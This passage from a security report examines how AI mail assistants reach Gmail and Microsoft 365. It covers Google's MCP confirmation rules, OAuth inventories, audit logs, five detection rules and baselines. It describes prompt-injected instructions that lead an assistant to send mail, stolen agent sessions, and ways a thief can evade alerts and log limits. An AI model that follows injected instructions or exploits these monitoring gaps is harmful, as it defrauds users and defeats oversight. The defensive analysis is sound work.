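Such a vendor would have to move to the Scaled tier, where Google charges for MCP access to Gmail, Calendar and Drive from the first request. *AI: Google Puts a Toll Gate on AI Agents* (Parekh, 2026) gives the price as $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests. Maria's 400 calls would then cost 4 to 20 cents a day, and the same use by all 200 employees would cost $8 to $40 a day. At one request per message, indexing 200 mailboxes the size of Maria's would take eight million requests and cost $800 to $4,000, and the 30-day limit could make that a monthly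 expense.

A quota also slows down a thief. At 5,000 requests a day and one message per request, a thief would need eight days to copy Maria's mailbox, and might use up the vendor's allowance and attract attention. Copying would take less time if one request returned a whole thread, and a thief who took over a vendor on the Scaled tier would have higher limits. Google's rate limits may also slow down security products. The security vendor Netskope gives this warning about its data-protection service to customers who stay on its shared service account instead of switching to their own Google project. Maria's firm could ask whether the assistant's vendor also lets customers use their own project, which would give the firm an allowance that other customers cannot exhaust.

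### Whether Google blocks agents on the older interfaces

Press accounts of the February deadline differ. Help Net Security reports that "technical enforcement" begins on 1 February 2027, while Infosecurity Magazine says the new routes will replace the REST interfaces for agents. A reader could conclude that an agent still using REST will stop working that day.

An AI agent that calls Google's REST APIs directly will probably keep working, but it breaks Google's terms. The addendum, as Smith quotes it, requires a tool that "is or is driven by an AI Agent" to use a Google MCP server. If a developer ignores this or disguises an agent as an ordinary app, Google may restrict the tool's access or suspend the account. Google will also impose a technical limit, holding agents that call REST directly to the Standard quotas even if the developer pays for the Scaled tier. Smith, Gerke and Playtech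 all report this limit, and none of them describes an automatic block. Conventional apps, such as a nightly backup, can carry on as before.

The difference matters for security because Google attaches the confirmation to the route, not to the token. If Maria has approved `gmail.compose`, her assistant's token permits sending. The public Gmail MCP server cannot send, and the partner version can stop to ask her first. But if REST still accepts the token, software can send the same message through REST without asking her. An honest vendor will not do this after February, but a thief with a copied token has no reason to respect Google's terms. A lower quota would not stop the thief either, because sending a fraudulent invoice takes only one request.

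Google could close this gap by refusing to send mail over REST for any client registered as an agent. Until it does, the new confirmation does not limit what the token can do. `gmail.readonly` remains the safer scope for an assistant that only needs to read mail.

### Who decides when Maria is asked

Accounts of the confirmation rule differ. Help Net Security says the MCP servers and the CLI require user confirmation for sensitive operations such as sending mail, changing who can open a Drive file and making bulk edits. Mynavi News says Google asks the user to confirm according to a policy the administrator sets, for example when mail is sent outside the company. Dotekomanie and Gerke also say administrators can require confirmation.

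These descriptions are consistent if Google supplies the confirmation mechanism and the administrator sets the rules for using it. Google lists "built-in user confirmations" and administrator controls as features of the same infrastructure. That doesn't establish whether every outgoing message triggers a confirmation, or whether an administrator can turn confirmations off completely. Maria's administrator should therefore check the setting in the admin console, then have the assistant send two test messages, one to a colleague and one to an outside address.

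The question reaches Maria by an indirect path. Google's developer documentation describes user approvals that use "form elicitation", a feature of MCP that lets a server ask for input in the middle of a tool call. Cloudflare's *Agents can respond to MCP elicitation requests* (2026) sets out how this works:

1. The agent's software asks the server to carry out an action.
2. The server pauses and sends back a request for the user's input.
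3. The agent's software shows the request to the user.
4. The user accepts, declines or cancels, and the agent's software passes the answer to the server.

The vendor's software therefore relays both the confirmation question to Maria and her answer. If it keeps the language model out of this step, a stranger's hidden instructions cannot make the assistant approve its own message. But a dishonest vendor, or a thief running different software with a stolen token, could return "accept" without showing Maria anything. This may be why Google restricts the sending tools to partners, although Smith notes that Google has not explained who qualifies.

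MCP has a second mode, URL mode, that could avoid the problem. The agent's software asks the user for consent to open a web page, and the user completes the step there. If Google used this mode and Maria approved the message on Google's page, the vendor's software could not answer for her. But she would have to leave what she was doing and wait for a page to load each time.

Some agents cannot show a confirmation question, perhaps because they run overnight with nobody at the screen. An agent built with Cloudflare's tools reports to the server which question modes it supports. If it supports none, the server can use a fallback, and for outgoing mail the safe fallback is to leave a draft.

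The agent's developer can also build the pause into the agent itself. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a workflow that can wait months for an approval, whereas a question from an MCP server typically stays open for minutes. The longer wait suits a payment that a manager must approve after a holiday. However, the pause protects Maria only while the vendor's software works as intended.

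### The burden of confirmation

Suppose 40 of the 400 calls Maria's assistant makes each day send a message, and 10 of those messages go outside the firm. The table is based on an eight-hour day and 30 seconds to read each request properly.

| What needs confirmation | Requests a day | One request every | Reading time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 400 | 72 seconds | 3 hours 20 minutes |
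| Every message sent | 40 | 12 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Only messages sent outside the firm | 10 | 48 minutes | 5 minutes |

Confirming every call would take more of Maria's time than the assistant could plausibly save. Twenty minutes of confirmations a day might be acceptable if the assistant writes good replies, but she could spend the same time reading drafts and pressing "send" herself. Confirming only external messages is the one rule in the table that preserves most of the benefit.

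It also leaves 30 internal messages a day unchecked. A misled assistant could write to the firm's finance department in Maria's name and ask a colleague to change a supplier's bank details. The colleague might trust that message more than one from outside. The administrator could add a rule, such as requiring confirmation for any message to the finance team that mentions an account number. The other 360 calls, which read and organise mail, also run without confirmation. This is reasonable as long as nothing the assistant reads can leave by another route, such as the web address in the EchoLeak attack.

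### Whether people notice a bad request

Suppose one external message in 1,000 is harmful. Maria would see one about every 100 working days, after approving roughly a thousand harmless ones. She would probably stop reading the requests carefully because almost all of them should be approved. Security specialists call this approval fatigue.

The EvilTokens attacks show that people sometimes approve bad requests. But Huntress could not count the people who saw the same page and refused, so its figures do not give an approval rate. Those victims were also responding to a deceptive message from outside, while Maria would be responding to an assistant that is usually right.

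In Shi and colleagues' tests of Progent, automatic rules stopped nearly all the attacks even when nobody reviewed the requests for wider permission, so a careless user added little risk. Carelessness would be much riskier with an assistant that relied on its user to catch every bad message.

*How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* reports that Google's testers planted instructions in emails, documents and web pages to see whether Gemini, its AI assistant, would bypass confirmation prompts. Google publishes no success rate, and the test could not show whether users read the prompts. Measuring that would take an experiment that mixes a few bad requests into several weeks of ordinary ones and counts how many people refuse the bad ones. Without such results, vendors' claims that a human "stays in control" show only that users have a confirmation button, not that it stops bad requests.

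The wording of the request probably matters as well. Maria can judge "Send `invoice-2026-06.pdf` to `accounts@example.com`" in a few seconds, but "Allow Gmail action?" doesn't give her enough information to decide. The details should come from the call that Google is about to carry out, because a misled assistant could describe a harmful message in reassuring words. According to Zhou and Zhang, the research system SUDP binds the user's approval to a standard description of the operation, and a separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches.

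### Asking less often

Maria would have more attention for each confirmation request if she received fewer, so several designs aim to limit requests to those worth making. Gemini does routine research without interrupting the user. Before Gemini changes anything on a website or in a connected tool, Google's Action Safety Agent, a separate component, compares the user's request, the steps so far and the exact action proposed. If the action has real-world consequences, it asks for confirmation, even when the user has chosen "Always allow" for that tool.

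Deciding case by case whether to ask for confirmation should catch some mistakes that a fixed rule would miss, such as a reply to the right person that has nothing to do with the user's request. But the software can also decide wrongly, and Google does not say how often it fails to ask. Maria's administrator can test a fixed rule about external mail in an afternoon, but case-by-case decisions are harder to test because they might change from one message to the next.

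Anthropic leaves more of the choice to its customers. Its assistant, Claude, can now send Gmail messages. TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* explains that Claude asks permission by default, although the headline warns that it can send messages without asking. On team and enterprise plans, administrators can let members turn off these permission requests or keep them on for everyone. Users reacted with enthusiasm and alarm, and one feared that Claude might reveal his costs or another client's intellectual property.

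Researchers have also tried to learn what a user would answer. Zhou and Zhang survey three approaches. The first uses a user's earlier sharing preferences to predict whether they would share a piece of data in a given context. The second, the Janus system, applies the user's standing rules and passes any call those rules don't allow to a permission assistant, which can consult the user. The third lets people write reusable rules to allow, ask about or deny actions based on their consequences.

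For Maria, a standing rule might allow invoices to go to the accountant, require her approval for any new recipient, and block payroll files from being sent. If eight of her ten external messages a day went to known recipients on familiar business, she would have to approve only two. She could also read the rule and correct it. A system trained to predict her answers is harder to inspect, and if she has been approving everything out of habit, it will treat those approvals as her preferences.

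Under Zhou and Zhang's distinction between information and authority, Maria's past choices may help the assistant decide when to ask, but they are not permission for a new kind of action. A cautious system would use its predictions to skip questions about small, reversible actions like labelling a message, but it would still need her answer for a first payment request to a new address.

### How Microsoft compares

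Microsoft limits some actions earlier, when it grants permission. The `Mail.ReadWrite` permission does not allow sending, so Maria confirms each email by clicking "send" herself, and a thief who copies the token can't send email with it either. For assistants that need to send email, Microsoft's mail service, Exchange, has mail flow rules that can block a message because of its recipient or content, or hold it until a manager approves it. These rules apply no matter who or what wrote the message, but an administrator has to set them up.

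Microsoft also limits how many requests an application can make through Microsoft Graph. Playtech, citing Business Insider, reports that these limits differ from Google's new charging system for agents, and asks whether Microsoft might follow Google. For now, Microsoft 365 permissions give a firm a stronger way to stop an agent from sending email, while Google has a more developed system for requesting confirmation of individual actions by outside agents.

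### The dispute over the managed route

Business customers and developers immediately objected to Google's new rules, complaining that they could complicate building agents that use their business data (The Information, *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*). *Google quer controlar como agentes de IA acessam o Gmail* (Fraga, 2026) describes criticism over cost, restrictions and security.

The objection about cost is weaker for an ordinary mail assistant than for one that reads everything in advance. Parekh's price of a few cents a day per user is unlikely to decide whether a business product survives. Indexing entire mailboxes every month could cost a firm of 200 people thousands of dollars, and a free or hobby project may be unable to afford even a few cents a day per user. The definition of an agent is also broad, and Smith thinks it plausibly includes a personal script that passes someone's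 inbox to a language model.

Lock-in is a more serious concern. MCP is an open standard, but Google runs the servers and chooses their tools. If a developer's assistant downloads attachments through REST, the developer cannot add a tool for this to Google's server, and after February cannot keep using REST without breaking the terms. Customers also lose some choice, because a vendor may drop a feature that Maria and her administrator had both approved.

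The rules also give some competitors an advantage over others. Anthropic's connector can send and forward mail, while a small developer granted the same scopes by the same user can only create drafts. Parekh describes Google's arrangement as a toll gate with Gemini already inside. He compares it with restrictions on agents at Amazon, banks and airlines, and expects Google's terms to be a first offer in a negotiation. The complaint is mainly about who pays, who gets the full set of tools and who sets the terms, rather than about safety, because Google puts its own agent through confirmation checks too.

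Google's case depends on where the checks take place. *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026), by two Google executives, presents the managed servers and the gateway as one set of security controls. It argues, in a passage Help Net Security quotes, that policy checks and human confirmation "have to live in the request path". A check inside the vendor's product protects Maria only if the vendor built it well, and her administrator can rarely find out whether it did. A check at Google works the same way for every agent that takes the managed route, and her firm can set it once. Google also cites API abuse and unintended transfers of large amounts of data as reasons for the usage tiers. The servers can return summaries instead of raw data, so less of Maria's mail may need to leave Google.

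This is a good argument for a managed route, and MCP lets the server pause and ask the user, which a plain REST request does not. But it does not justify all of the rules. Google could enforce a firm's DLP rules on a message sent through REST, because the request contains the same recipient, text and attachment. Safety also does not require keeping attachment downloads out of the Gmail server, since an agent can already read the text of every message. Google could answer much of the criticism by publishing the criteria for partner access and offering the missing tools to any vendor that meets them.

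Maria's administrator has a more immediate decision to make before 1 February. The vendor should say whether it has moved to the MCP servers, whether it has partner access, and which features will disappear without that access. If the vendor plans to stay on REST, the firm would be relying on a connection that Google may cut off and that lets the assistant send mail without human confirmation.

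## Tracking grants and detecting misuse

Whichever route the vendor chooses, Maria's administrator needs two things to notice when the assistant's access goes wrong: a list of what is connected to the firm's accounts and a record of what each connection does. Google and Microsoft supply much of both, but some of the most useful records are available only with certain licences.

### Listing what is connected

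Google's admin console has three lists under "API controls": configured apps, which the administrator has trusted, limited or blocked; accessed apps, which have reached Google data; and apps pending review, which employees have requested. The accessed list is the actual inventory. It shows each app's name, client ID, verification status, number of users and scopes, and the administrator can download it as a spreadsheet. A new app typically takes 24 to 48 hours to appear.

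The list shows how many users each app has but not their names, and the fields Google describes don't include the dates of approval or last use. An app with one user might be Maria's new assistant or one that a colleague tried in 2023 and forgot. The administrator has to get the names and dates from the logs.

On Microsoft 365, each connected app has a service principal, listed under "Enterprise applications" in Entra. A separate record holds each delegated grant. Graeber's *ChatGPT in your inbox?*, from the security company Red Canary, examines one of these records. The record lists the app, the user and the scopes, and its `ConsentType` field shows whether the grant covers one person or everyone. The copy in the audit log also has fields for the dates of creation and last change, but Graeber has never seen either filled in. Microsoft stores application permissions elsewhere, so an inventory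 of delegated grants alone would omit the software with the widest access.

| What to record | Google Workspace | Microsoft 365 |
|---|---|---|
| User | OAuth log | `PrincipalId` in the grant record |
| Scopes | App list | `Scope` in the grant record |
| Date of approval | Grant event in the OAuth log | "Consent to application" event in the audit log |
| Last use | Latest API call in the OAuth log, if the firm's edition records calls | Sign-in logs |
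| Publisher | Ownership and verification status in the app list | Owner organisation and verified-publisher badge |

The administrator should also record who in the firm is responsible for each app, because the user who approved it may have left and someone must be able to say whether the firm still needs it.

### What a stolen Claude session reveals about the list

An inventory records which applications have access, but not who is giving them instructions. In August 2026 Anthropic emailed some users of its assistant, Claude, to warn them that a criminal had been using their accounts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (2026) and Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (2026) quote the email at length. The criminal had used infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords and session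 cookies from a computer. Websites use session cookies to recognize browsers that have already signed in, so anyone with a copy can get in without a password or a second factor.

Anthropic said the thief used the stolen sessions to consume usage the victims had paid for. It signed the affected users out, removed their saved cards and refunded the charges it identified as unauthorised. The published passages of the email do not mention Gmail or any other connected service.

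Some reports went further and warned that a stolen Claude session could reach a connected Gmail account through a grant that administrators could neither see nor revoke. The claim about reaching Gmail is right in principle. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can search, read, send and forward mail in a connected account. By default it asks for approval before sending, but that request would go to the thief. Claude cannot open Gmail attachments, though it can read many kinds of file in a connected Drive. None of the published reports on the email describes the thief reading anyone's mail.

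The claim is accurate for a personal Gmail account, which has no administrator, but its second half is wrong for a work account like Maria's. Her administrator can find Claude among the accessed apps in the Google console and block it. Anthropic's help page shows the message employees see when their administrator has not yet approved the connection. If the administrator changes Gmail from unrestricted to restricted, Google revokes the tokens of every app the firm has not marked as trusted. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, the plan's owner must also turn on the connectors before any member can use them.

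Still, the administrator would see only that Claude had a grant. Requests made for the thief would carry the same client ID as requests made for Maria, and would probably come from the same servers. Anthropic also stores the mail Claude retrieves with the chat that used it. A thief could therefore read old mail in the chat history without sending Google a request that its logs would show. If Maria had connected her work mail to a personal Claude plan, the firm would have no record of the sign-in to Claude either.

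A thief can often reach the mail more directly than through the connector. The identity company Okta examined infostealer data from 5,871 computers, released on Telegram on 2 August 2026. It found 561 Anthropic session tokens on 404 of the machines, and 164 of those tokens had not expired. It also found 9,213 unexpired Google tokens, and 4,144 of the machines, about 71 per cent, held at least one Google token. An unexpired token may already have stopped working, and many of these accounts will be personal. But a thief with access to Maria's computer would probably find her Google session there too, and could open Gmail without using the connector.

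The inventory has other gaps. An agent that operates Maria's browser uses her own session, so there is no grant to list. EvilTokens victims approved a sign-in rather than an unfamiliar application, so their firms' app lists may have looked normal. Google keeps domain-wide delegation on a separate page, which the administrator also has to check. *Block third-party apps in Google Workspace*, a help page from the software vendor Trelica, reports that some apps don't appear in Google's list, apparently because of a fault. Administrators can still block these apps by adding them manually.

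### What the logs record

Google's OAuth log records each approval and revocation, with the user, the app and the scopes. It can also record each request an app makes with its token. Google's *OAuth Token Audit Activity Events* describes these entries as an app calling a method "on behalf of" a user, which helps an investigator distinguish the assistant's actions from Maria's. Each entry can include the size of the response in bytes and the network the request came from.

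According to Google's *OAuth log events*, API call events are available only with Enterprise Standard and Plus, Education Standard and Plus, and Cloud Identity Premium. Google's cheaper Business editions accept up to 300 users, so a 200-person firm may well use one of them. In that case, its administrator would see that Maria connected the assistant in March, but not what the assistant did afterwards.

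Google has added three fields for agents. One shows whether an agent performed the action. Another identifies the agent, but includes its product name only for automations built in Workspace Studio. The third, "User approved", is "True" if the user confirmed the action and blank otherwise. A blank could mean that Maria refused, nobody asked her, or the request came by a route without confirmations. The two test messages that the administrator sends to check the confirmation setting would also show how these fields look for an outside vendor's assistant.

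The Gmail log covers what happens to messages. Google's *Gmail Activity Events* lists event types for the first time someone opens, answers or forwards a message, for automatic forwarding by Gmail, and for attachment downloads. The emphasis on first times is a weakness here because Maria opened most of her 40,000 messages long ago, so the log may not show an intruder reading them again.

Google (2025) made the Gmail log available to customers who don't have its more expensive investigation tool. It also added a "message content accessed" event, designed to show when Gemini, Google's own assistant, reads mail for a user. Administrators still need the API call events in the OAuth log to track assistants from other companies.

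Microsoft splits the same information among several logs:

| Event | Google Workspace | Microsoft 365 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | OAuth log | Entra audit log |
| Token use | API call events in the OAuth log, on the editions named above | Sign-in logs for token renewals. Graph activity logs for each request, with an Entra ID P1 licence and paid storage |
| Messages read | API call events for apps. Gmail log for first openings and for Gemini | `MailItemsAccessed` in the mailbox audit log |
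| Messages sent | Gmail log, matched with API call events | Mailbox audit log and Graph activity logs |
| Agent or user? | The client ID identifies the app in the OAuth log | The application ID identifies the app |

Investigators can use the `MailItemsAccessed` event to see which messages an application opened. Microsoft once reserved this event for more expensive licences but has since extended it to standard ones, so an administrator should confirm that it is on. According to Microsoft, if a mailbox produces more than 1,000 records of individual messages being opened within 24 hours, Exchange stops recording the event for that mailbox for a day. A busy agent could reach this limit in the morning, and an attacker could then read mail that afternoon without leaving this kind of record.

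An application ID distinguishes Maria's actions from her assistant's only if the assistant has its own ID. It doesn't have one when it works through her browser session or a shared broker.

Log volume is another difficulty. If an assistant made 400 calls a day for each of the firm's 200 employees, Google would record 80,000 calls a day. Google's ordinary export is limited to 100,000 rows, a little over one day's activity, while the investigation tool can export 30 million, or just over a year's. The firm should decide before an incident where to keep the logs and for how long, because it can't recover entries the provider has already deleted.

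### Five detection rules

A small firm cannot read every entry, so it needs alerts for the few that deserve attention. The rules below follow the order in which an administrator would normally use them, from the approval of an app to signs that someone may be diverting mail.

**A new grant with mail scopes.** This rule takes the least work, because grants are rare compared with the activity that follows them. The administrator can search for grants by scope in Google's investigation tool. Google's simpler alerts, called reporting rules, cannot filter by scope or product. A firm that has only these could set an alert for every grant and read the scopes by hand. If each of the 200 employees connected two apps a year, that would mean about eight alerts a week. Usually an employee has only connected a tool that the firm allows or reconnected one that stopped working.

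**A rare or new publisher.** An app that one person uses deserves more attention than one that 150 people have used for years. Maria's assistant would trigger this rule on its first day, as would any small vendor's product or a trial by one department. The administrator can look up the publisher and ask the employee what the app is for. The administrator should ask by phone or in person, because an intruder who controls the mailbox could answer an email. This rule would not have caught the Drift theft, because the thieves used a supplier that customers already trusted.

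**A known app calling from a new network** may be a sign of theft, because someone who copies a vendor's tokens will often use them from somewhere else. Google's OAuth log can show the autonomous system number, which identifies the network operator, but the administrator has to add that column to the results. Google describes the log's IP address as the user's, so a test request can show whether the vendor's servers appear there. Harmless changes also trigger this rule, such as when a vendor changes hosting companies or opens a new data centre, or when someone travels with a laptop that runs an agent. A vendor can usually confirm a planned move within a day. The rule won't catch a thief who works through the vendor's own servers, as with a stolen Claude session.

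A jump in the number of messages an agent reads can be a sign of misuse. If Maria's assistant normally makes 400 calls a day, an alert at 2,000 would catch someone who tried to copy her mailbox in a week. It would also go off when the assistant first indexes her mail, when she asks it to find every contract since 2019, and perhaps once a month if Google's 30-day limit forces the vendor to rebuild the index. The threshold is harder to set for an agent than for a person, because an agent's normal day is less regular. Response size is a useful second measure, because one request can return a whole thread. A thief could stay under the threshold by reading 1,500 extra messages a day, and would need 27 days to copy all 40,000 messages in the mailbox.

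**New forwarding rules.** The EvilTokens attackers used forwarding rules, so this alert deserves a prompt response despite being last in the list. An employee may have set up forwarding to cover a holiday or send invoices to the accounts system. A rule that also deletes the original message is much harder to explain. Gmail logs each automatically forwarded message, so an alert based on that log comes after the first message has left. Exchange can log the creation of the rule itself. If the assistant has no permission to change mailbox settings, the administrator can rule it out as the creator and focus on who has signed in as Maria.

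An agent that follows a stranger's hidden instructions may trigger none of these alerts. It could read one confidential message and send one reply, using an approved app on its usual network.

Several vendors publish versions of the consent rule. Elastic has one that uses Entra's audit logs (*Microsoft Entra ID Illicit Consent Grant via Registered Application*) and one that uses Microsoft 365's (*Microsoft 365 Illicit Consent Grant via Registered Application*). A firm that already collects those logs could start from these rules rather than write its own.

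### ChatGPT and a test mailbox

Graeber works through a complete example of the first rule. On 2 December 2025 a user named TestUser, at an organisation named ContosoCorp, connected ChatGPT to a Microsoft 365 account. Entra recorded two events, about 0.12 seconds apart, with the same correlation ID, which marks them as parts of one action:

1. **"Add service principal"**, at 20:22:16.119 UTC. Entra created a record for ChatGPT in the organisation, so the app was new there. The event gives the app's ID, the ID of the organisation that owns it, and eight addresses to which Microsoft may send users back after they sign in.
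2. **"Consent to application"**, at 20:22:16.237 UTC. The user approved `Mail.Read`, `offline_access`, `profile` and `openid`. The last two identify the user, and `offline_access` provides lasting access.

The second event contains most of what an investigator needs. `IsAdminConsent` is "False", so the user approved the request without administrator rights. The consent type is "Principal", so the grant covers only this user. The permission field begins with empty brackets, `[] =>`, where any previous grant would appear, so the approval was new. The event also gives the user's IP address and lists the user agent as `EvoSTS`, which Graeber says indicates the ordinary consent screen.

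To establish who made the app, Graeber compares the owner's ID with the organisation's own ID and two Microsoft IDs. It matches none of them, so a third party made the app. Anyone can name an app "ChatGPT", so the name does not prove that the third party was OpenAI. The return addresses are better evidence, because seven of the eight are on OpenAI's or ChatGPT's domains, where an impostor could not collect the authorization codes. The eighth points to the user's own computer and is probably left over from development.

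Graeber presents the case as a hypothetical illustration, confirms that the app was OpenAI's genuine product and classifies the result as benign. The log entries are real, though some details are disguised, and the investigation followed steps similar to those Red Canary took in an actual incident. Hackread's *Entra ID OAuth Consent Can Grant ChatGPT Access to Emails* nevertheless describes TestUser as an employee at Contoso Corp, the name of a fictional company that Microsoft uses in its examples.

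The events record only that ChatGPT had permission to read mail. Finding out whether it opened any, and which messages, requires the mailbox audit log or the Graph activity logs. The events also can't be used to determine whether the user understood the request or whether the firm had approved the product, which Graeber lists among the questions an investigator has to answer.

Graeber's suggested alert combines five conditions. The grant is new, it includes a commonly abused permission, an ordinary user approved it, the app was not already in the organisation, and neither the organisation nor Microsoft owns the app. Together these keep the number of alerts low, but each leaves something out:

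- If a second employee approves the same malicious app, Entra has no new service principal to record and the alert stays silent. An attacker who deceived ten employees would trigger it once.
- An administrator who approves a malicious app triggers nothing, although that approval could cover the whole firm.
- The list of permissions comes from Microsoft's default policy, so it has the same gap for `Mail.Send`, which a firm should add.

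A firm that uses Microsoft's managed consent policy should now rarely see this exact sequence, because a request for `Mail.Read` would go to an administrator. The alert is most useful to firms that wrote their own, looser policies.

### How many firms monitor their grants

Most organisations seem to do little to track OAuth grants, if a security vendor's figures are right. A partner-contributed article in The Hacker News reports research by Material Security in which 80 per cent of security leaders called unmanaged grants a critical or significant risk. About 45 per cent of organisations did nothing to monitor grants at scale, and 33 per cent relied on manual processes such as spreadsheets and occasional reviews.

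The article doesn't give the number of respondents, how Material chose them, the size of their firms or the wording of the questions. Material sells a product that monitors grants, so it benefits if the problem looks widespread. At best, the figures suggest that neglect is common. Independent research such as the study by Balash and colleagues has counted the apps that users connect, which doesn't show whether anyone at their employer checks them.

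Manual processes may also be more useful than the article suggests. It dismisses spreadsheets as a way to respond to threats, which is fair for a firm with thousands of connections. But an administrator at Maria's firm could find forgotten and unfamiliar apps with almost no effort by downloading Google's list each month and comparing it with the previous one. This would be far too slow for a theft like the one at Cloudflare.

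Material argues that the same grant is more dangerous on an account with years of sensitive mail than on a new employee's, so a firm should review the finance director's connections before an intern's. Its product combines the sensitivity of the account's mail with the app publisher's reputation and changes in the calls each app makes, and it can revoke a grant automatically when the combined risk is high enough. The article does not report how many real thefts the product has caught or how often it has cut off a legitimate app.

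## Whether machine speed and missing baselines weaken the controls

Several of these detection rules depend on knowing what is normal for an account or an application. Anomaly detection extends this idea by recording usual activity as a behavioural baseline and raising an alert when new activity differs enough from it. Google and several security companies argue that AI agents undermine such controls because agents work faster than people and have no human habits to compare against. These are separate problems. A fast agent can do more harm before anyone stops it, even if the alert is accurate. If an agent has no stable habits, there may never be an alert, even when it works slowly.

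### How a baseline works

*LEGION* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well language models investigate security records, includes a separate baseline for each of 60 job titles at an invented healthcare company. A compliance analyst, for example, signs in about three times a day, with a standard deviation of one. The sign-ins fall between 8 and 10 a.m., noon and 2 p.m., or 3 and 5 p.m. They come through Comcast, Charter or AT&T, and about 15 per cent use a virtual private network.

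A simple detector measures how far a new value *x* lies from the average *μ*, in standard deviations *σ*:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

If the analyst signs in nine times in a day, *z* is (9 − 3) / 1 = 6, and a detector set to alert above 3 would flag that day's count. It could flag a 3 a.m. sign-in through an unfamiliar provider without any calculation. The method makes mistakes even for people. Compliance analysts open many files for good reasons, and *LEGION* uses these bursts of reading as decoys because the bursts resemble theft.

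The usual signals change when the activity comes from an assistant in the cloud:

| Signal | Maria at her desk | Her assistant on the vendor's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Mostly the working day | Any hour, since mail also arrives at night |
| Place | The office or her home | The vendor's data centre, wherever Maria is |
| Device | Her laptop and phone | Servers that the vendor may replace at any time |
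| Volume | Limited by how fast she reads | Anything from one message to the whole mailbox |

The hour and device of an agent's sign-in are much less useful for spotting a thief. Location is still useful, but it shows where the vendor's servers are instead of where Maria is. Microsoft determines location from the internet address and lowers a user's risk score for sign-ins from places an administrator has marked as trusted. An administrator who trusted the vendor's addresses to stop false alarms could therefore make a thief working from the vendor's servers harder to detect. But the vendor's network probably changes less often than Maria's, so a request from an unknown network stands out more.

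Call volume is still easy to count, but its usefulness for detecting a thief depends on how much it normally varies. Suppose an agent that only files invoices averages 30 calls a day, with a standard deviation of 3. A thief who adds 30 calls would push the total ten standard deviations above average. If Maria's general assistant averages 400 calls a day with a standard deviation of 300, a thief could add 600 calls and push the total only two standard deviations above average.

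### The case that agents weaken the controls

Google says it built its REST interfaces "for human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. In a conventional app, each request follows from something Maria clicked, and her pace limits the number of requests. An agent's valid token shows that she connected the software, but it is weak evidence that she wanted any particular request.

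Google's argument about intent is more convincing than its argument about pace. Backup programs have long used these interfaces at night, without being limited by how fast a person can click, although their developers decided in advance what the programs would do.

Netskope's *AI Agents and the OAuth Trust Problem at Scale* (2026) estimates that each agent holds around ten OAuth grants, so a firm of 1,000 people with five agents each would have 50,000 active tokens. Under the same assumptions, Maria's firm would have 10,000, far too many for one administrator to review by hand. The estimate comes from a company that sells products for managing such access.

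Netskope also lists five properties that it says make agents worse than ordinary third-party apps. Two of them, long-lived tokens and overly broad scopes, were already problems with ordinary apps such as Drift. The other three are newer: agents can act without a person's approval, are hard to observe, and can carry out open-ended sequences of actions. If almost any sequence may be legitimate, a record of past sequences does little to show whether the next one is.

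The lack of a baseline is also the main objection to treating agents like service accounts, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* calls deterministic. A service account that has copied the same three folders every night for a year has an obvious baseline, but Maria's assistant may search for a contract one day and summarise a dispute with a supplier the next.

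An attacker can also make malicious activity appear to come from a usual source. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* summarises a case from a September 2026 report by Google's threat-intelligence group. An attacker, apparently motivated by money, gained access to an organisation's cloud infrastructure and ran a group of AI agents there, so their requests came from the victim's legitimate internet addresses. The agents scanned for weaknesses, collected credentials, fixed technical problems and changed addresses without human help. The attacker planned, built and carried out the campaign in less than six hours, and Google says it compromised thousands of third-party credentials.

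A rule that flagged only unfamiliar networks might have missed those requests. But the agents belonged to the attacker, and an intruder using ordinary scripts could have sent requests from the same addresses. The case shows how agents can speed up an attack, but it is weaker evidence that a firm cannot monitor a mail assistant it has approved.

A firm may also be unable to recognise an agent from its behaviour. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this on a Windows computer with 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components, 9 harmless workloads and a set of "behavioural twins", programs that behave like an agent but connect to a service with no AI in it. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. The researchers' detector, which also identifies the remote service, flagged none of the twins. It found every agent in most of the five runs.

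The test was small, and when an agent ran occasionally, the detector found it in only about one scan in three. The test still supports Google's decision to require separate client IDs for agents, because an administrator has to know which records belong to an agent before comparing them with its past activity.

### Why some agents are easier to monitor than people

People's behavior is irregular too. Maria takes holidays, buys a new phone and works late before a deadline, and each change can look suspicious. An agent with one narrow job doesn't vary in these ways. If it checks a shared mailbox for invoices each night and saves them to one folder, a single request for the payroll file stands out.

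Giving the agent its own identity makes such a baseline possible. When an agent works through Maria's browser, its 400 calls a day mix with her own activity and distort both patterns. With a separate client ID, the administrator can examine the agent's activity separately from hers. A quota does not depend on past behaviour, so an agent on its first day faces the same limit as one with a year of history.

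Firms have also long governed software that has no human baseline. They limit a service account by its permissions, its keys and the addresses it may call from. Its working hours matter only if someone has set them. Microsoft reports risks for these accounts, which it calls workload identities, separately from risks for users, and has added another report for agents.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) gives some idea of how well human baselines detected attacks before AI agents came into use. Canale simulated a large technology company's systems, with 200 people, 343 devices, 23 services and 415,040 recorded events a day, and added 26 types of attack. One of his detectors learned what was normal for each person, device, service and program, then flagged new combinations and unusual volumes. It found 56 per cent of the attacks but raised 317 false alarms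 a day. When limited to ten false alarms a day, it found 7 per cent.

Those baselines covered software as well as people, so the result does not show which is easier to monitor. But it suggests that a firm relying only on a human baseline loses less than it might think when that baseline stops working. More specific baselines did better. Canale's detectors missed one kind of theft, reading unusually large amounts from a database, until he added a baseline for each account, table and hour, which caught 29 of 39 cases.

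Both sides are right about some agents, because missing baselines are a serious problem for an assistant that does whatever Maria asks but a small one for an agent that does the same job every night. Her firm can move some work to the second kind by giving invoice filing to a separate agent with its own client ID. Netskope thinks agents make OAuth much riskier, but it still recommends separate agents for separate functions and behavioural baselines for agents.

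### How much harm speed adds

A simple formula gives the number of actions an agent or thief can complete before the firm cuts off access:

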